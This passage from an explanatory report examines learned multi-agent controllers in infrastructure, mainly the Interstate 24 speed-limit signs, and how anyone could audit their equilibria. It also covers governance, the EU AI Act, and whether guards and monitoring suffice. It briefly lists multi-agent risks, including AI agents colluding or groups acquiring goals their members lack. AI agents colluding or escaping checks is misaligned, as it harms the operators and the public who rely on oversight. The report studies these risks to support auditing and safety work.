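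Estimates of the project's value vary even more. Gu and Han put the return at \$1.13 for every dollar spent, and Castro and Barbour at \$4.98. The two calculations use different lifespans and discount rates, but rare events also affect the estimates. Castro and Barbour count \$29.8 million in annual savings from fewer crashes, of which \$13.2 million comes from a fall in deaths from nine a year to eight.

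### How much credit the learned policies deserve

The learned policies controlled the signs for only the last 104 days (28%) of the year after the launch, and written rules controlled them for the rest. The 14% and the 26% therefore describe variable speed limits under both kinds of controller, and no one can separate the two using the published totals.

Castro and Barbour also break down the results by phase, comparing each with the average for the same dates in earlier years.

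| Phase | What set the limits | Primary crashes before | Primary crashes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Written rules | 448 | 369 | −18% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Written rules in the new software | 827 | 822 | −1% |
| March to December 2024 | Learned policies | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% |

The learned policies look much better than the rules they replaced, but no better than the rules that ran during the first summer. The phases also differ in season, traffic and how familiar drivers were with the signs. During the phase with learned policies, the estimated cost of crashes rose by 14%, mainly because there were 30 crashes with serious injuries instead of 27.

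It is therefore unknown how much of the reduction the learned policies caused. There is good evidence that they give better and faster warnings than the written rules, so some safety benefit is plausible. A fairer test would alternate the two controllers week by week. The state didn't want to switch the signs off for an experiment because drivers would lose their protection, but this test would leave them on.

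### How far reliance has gone

On Interstate 24, a group of trained agents does safety-critical work every day within written rules, but this one example doesn't show that the practice is common. Current methods struggle with realistic constraints on MARL2Grid-TR (2026), a benchmark for power-grid control. The water controllers described in earlier sections worked only in simulation or on recorded data.

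Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that agents which learn from local information and messages from their neighbours would suit power, water and transport well. Such a system has no central controller whose failure could bring everything down. But they identify two obstacles. First, an agent can't easily tell which results it caused. A traffic signal may be rewarded for clearing its own queue quickly even when it sends the cars into a jam further on. Second, agents need to exchange information while they learn, over links that may be slow or unreliable.

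Ding and Pournaras want the agents to keep adapting when part of the network fails. Tests done before the failure would then no longer describe how the agents behave. The designers of the Nashville system avoided much of this difficulty by training one shared policy in a simulator.

Reliance on AI in general has gone much further. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks in the United States. They think adoption is moving faster than the safeguards, much as it did when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) adds that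 AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Both publications discuss many kinds of AI systems, and neither estimates how many are groups of agents that learned together.

Pendleton and colleagues give the power going out or the pipes running dry as an example of failure at a utility. A wasteful or unequal equilibrium sets off no alarm, so it requires a different kind of check.

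### Who is in a position to check a group

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written two studies of groups of language-model agents with government support. The first covers agents under a single organisation's control. *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, which introduces that study, states that a "collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The second study, from August 2026, examines what changes when agents from different organisations interact.

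*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents are under. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. At each step, new kinds of failure appear and more of the remedies are beyond the control of any one organisation. For each risk, the paper identifies who could act and notes where nobody currently can.

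Reid and colleagues consider only language-model agents and don't claim that the framework extends to reinforcement learning. But the distinction is useful for any group, because anyone estimating a payoff table must be able to run all the policies.

| Governance | Possible example | Who could run all the policies |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A utility's four valves, or the signs near Nashville | The operator |
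| Several, under agreed rules | Reservoirs on one river with different owners, or sellers in one marketplace | Nobody, unless the members give their policies to a shared body |
| No central authority | Agents that trade or negotiate across the open internet | Nobody, since no complete list of the agents exists |

In the middle row, owners may refuse to reveal how their agents behave. Competing sellers have an obvious reason to keep their pricing policies secret, and sharing them could help the sellers collude. A marketplace or a regulator could receive the policies in confidence and run the simulations. The operator of one reservoir can still test its own agent against guesses about how the others behave, but the regret it calculates will be only as reliable as those guesses.

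Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify the failures themselves. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They list seven factors that raise these risks:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't.
- Network effects: a small change spreads through the connections between agents.
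- Selection pressures: training or competition favours harmful traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents' reactions to each other feed back and grow, as in the stock-market crash of May 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make credible promises, or make threats that are too credible.
- Emergent agency: the group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack.
- Multi-agent security: attackers exploit the connections between agents.

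An auditor could use the list to decide what to simulate. For the four valves, the auditor could test for selection pressure by retraining them on their own rewards and checking whether their restraint lasts. The list doesn't show how large each risk is in a particular system. Reid and colleagues identify evaluating multi-agent systems as one of the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

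### What an equilibrium audit would need

An audit that estimates payoffs and looks for equilibria, using the methods in earlier sections, would need at least the following.

1. The exact policies in service, together with any masks and guards. A guard changes what an agent does, so an audit of the bare network would describe a system that nobody runs.
2. A statement of whether the policies still learn. Here the accounts of the Nashville system differ. Zhang and colleagues describe a policy that finished training in simulation, whereas Castro and Barbour write that the wider software "is now learning from real-world scenarios".
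3. The reward definitions, including any share of the neighbours' rewards, and a separate measure of what people want from the system. Regret in terms of the training reward can be zero while a town is short of water.
4. A simulator that somebody has compared with the field, and an estimate of its remaining error, which extra runs can't reduce.
5. Alternative policies for each agent, including newly trained ones.
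6. A new test after each change to the policies, the guards or the conditions.

The Nashville system comes close to meeting several of these needs. Zhang and colleagues have published the control algorithm and a recorded hour of traffic, and have tested the policy on a simulated copy of the route. The cameras also provide an unusually good record of real traffic. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any one sign would earn more reward under either of two other policies. The signs aren't interchangeable, so the auditor has to simulate $67\times2=134$ switches as well as the present arrangement. Hoeffding's formula gives about 1,800 runs of each to estimate all the payoffs to within 5% of their range with 95% confidence, or 243,000 runs in total. If simulating a two-hour run takes 12 minutes, the total is about five and a half years of processor time, or ten days on 200 processors. An operator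 could do this once, but might hesitate to repeat it for each of 16 releases.

It may also be the wrong test for this system. All the signs run one network for one department, so no sign has an owner who would gain by changing its policy alone. The department is effectively the only player among the signs, so comparing different policies for all 67 is more useful.

Drivers, however, choose for themselves. A driver may save time by ignoring a limit of 40, and a few who obey can slow everybody behind them. Gu and Han warn that commuters may get used to violating the limits if nobody enforces them, which would make the signs less effective. In the simulator, the researchers set the share of drivers who obey. An audit would have to let that share change in response to the signs and to what other drivers do.

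### What law and standards ask for

The rule about steps of 10 mph applies to neighbouring signs together, so an inspector cannot tell from one sign whether it complies. This old standard for road signs therefore already covers interaction between controllers, as does the local rule against a single high sign between two lower ones. But both rules restrict what the signs may show at one moment. None of the requirements that Zhang and colleagues list for the highway covers where the agents' behaviour will settle, or whether a different policy would serve drivers better.

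The text of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes somewhat further. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Most of the duties, such as managing risks, keeping logs and making human oversight possible, concern a single AI system and the company that provides it. Two provisions mention interaction. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

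Neither article prescribes a method, so an equilibrium analysis could be one way to comply, though the Act doesn't require it. How the Act applies would also depend on what counts as one system. If one company sells a utility all four valve controllers as a package, the duties on accuracy and robustness plausibly apply to the group. If four companies sell one controller each, every controller could pass its own assessment while the group wastes water. Article 72 would then be the main provision that covers the problem, but each provider would see only its own part of it.

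### Whether guards and monitoring are enough

An operator could reasonably argue that this analysis is unnecessary. On Interstate 24, masking and guards enforce the hard limits whatever the network has learned. Staff can watch the signs, cameras measure real traffic without depending on a simulator, and the state can fall back on the written rules. An equilibrium audit would take a great deal of computing to produce a figure that might be wrong because of a simulator error. Engineers run many complicated systems safely by keeping them within limits and responding when results get worse.

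This argument is strong when one organisation runs all the agents, the dangers are known in advance and poor results show up quickly. Verified constraints like Riley's can make it stronger. But guards respond only to behaviour that somebody thought to prohibit, and operators who monitor the system see only what they measure.

On the highway, for example, Gu and Han found that peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier than before the signs went live and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think the speed-limit system's cautious settings are the likely reason. If so, no guard would have reacted, because each limit was legal and matched the traffic. The warnings would still have counted as correct because the traffic ahead was slow, even though the signs may have helped to slow it.

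Other explanations are possible. Westbound traffic grew by 10.3%, travel times had already been rising, and Gu and Han credit the signs with slowing that rise. Written rules also controlled the signs for the first nine months. An earlier and longer rush hour may be acceptable in exchange for fewer injuries, but somebody has to decide that, and the count of guard corrections doesn't show that the trade-off exists.

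Better monitoring could find this kind of problem without game theory. The operator could run a second controller on the same live data, as Zhang and colleagues did with the written rules, and simulate how traffic would have moved under it. Outside evaluators can also help if they can get the data. Gu and Han found this difficult even though the state sponsored their work, because consultants and contractors hold many of the records.

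Equilibrium analysis becomes worth the effort when the agents serve different interests. Suppose the meters show that farms receive far less water than factories. The utility could retrain the valves, but if the unequal division is an equilibrium, the new policies may well produce the same division. If the utility changes the rewards instead, it would want to check before installing anything whether some valve could still gain by taking more. It can't learn this from past deliveries, because they were all made under the old rewards.
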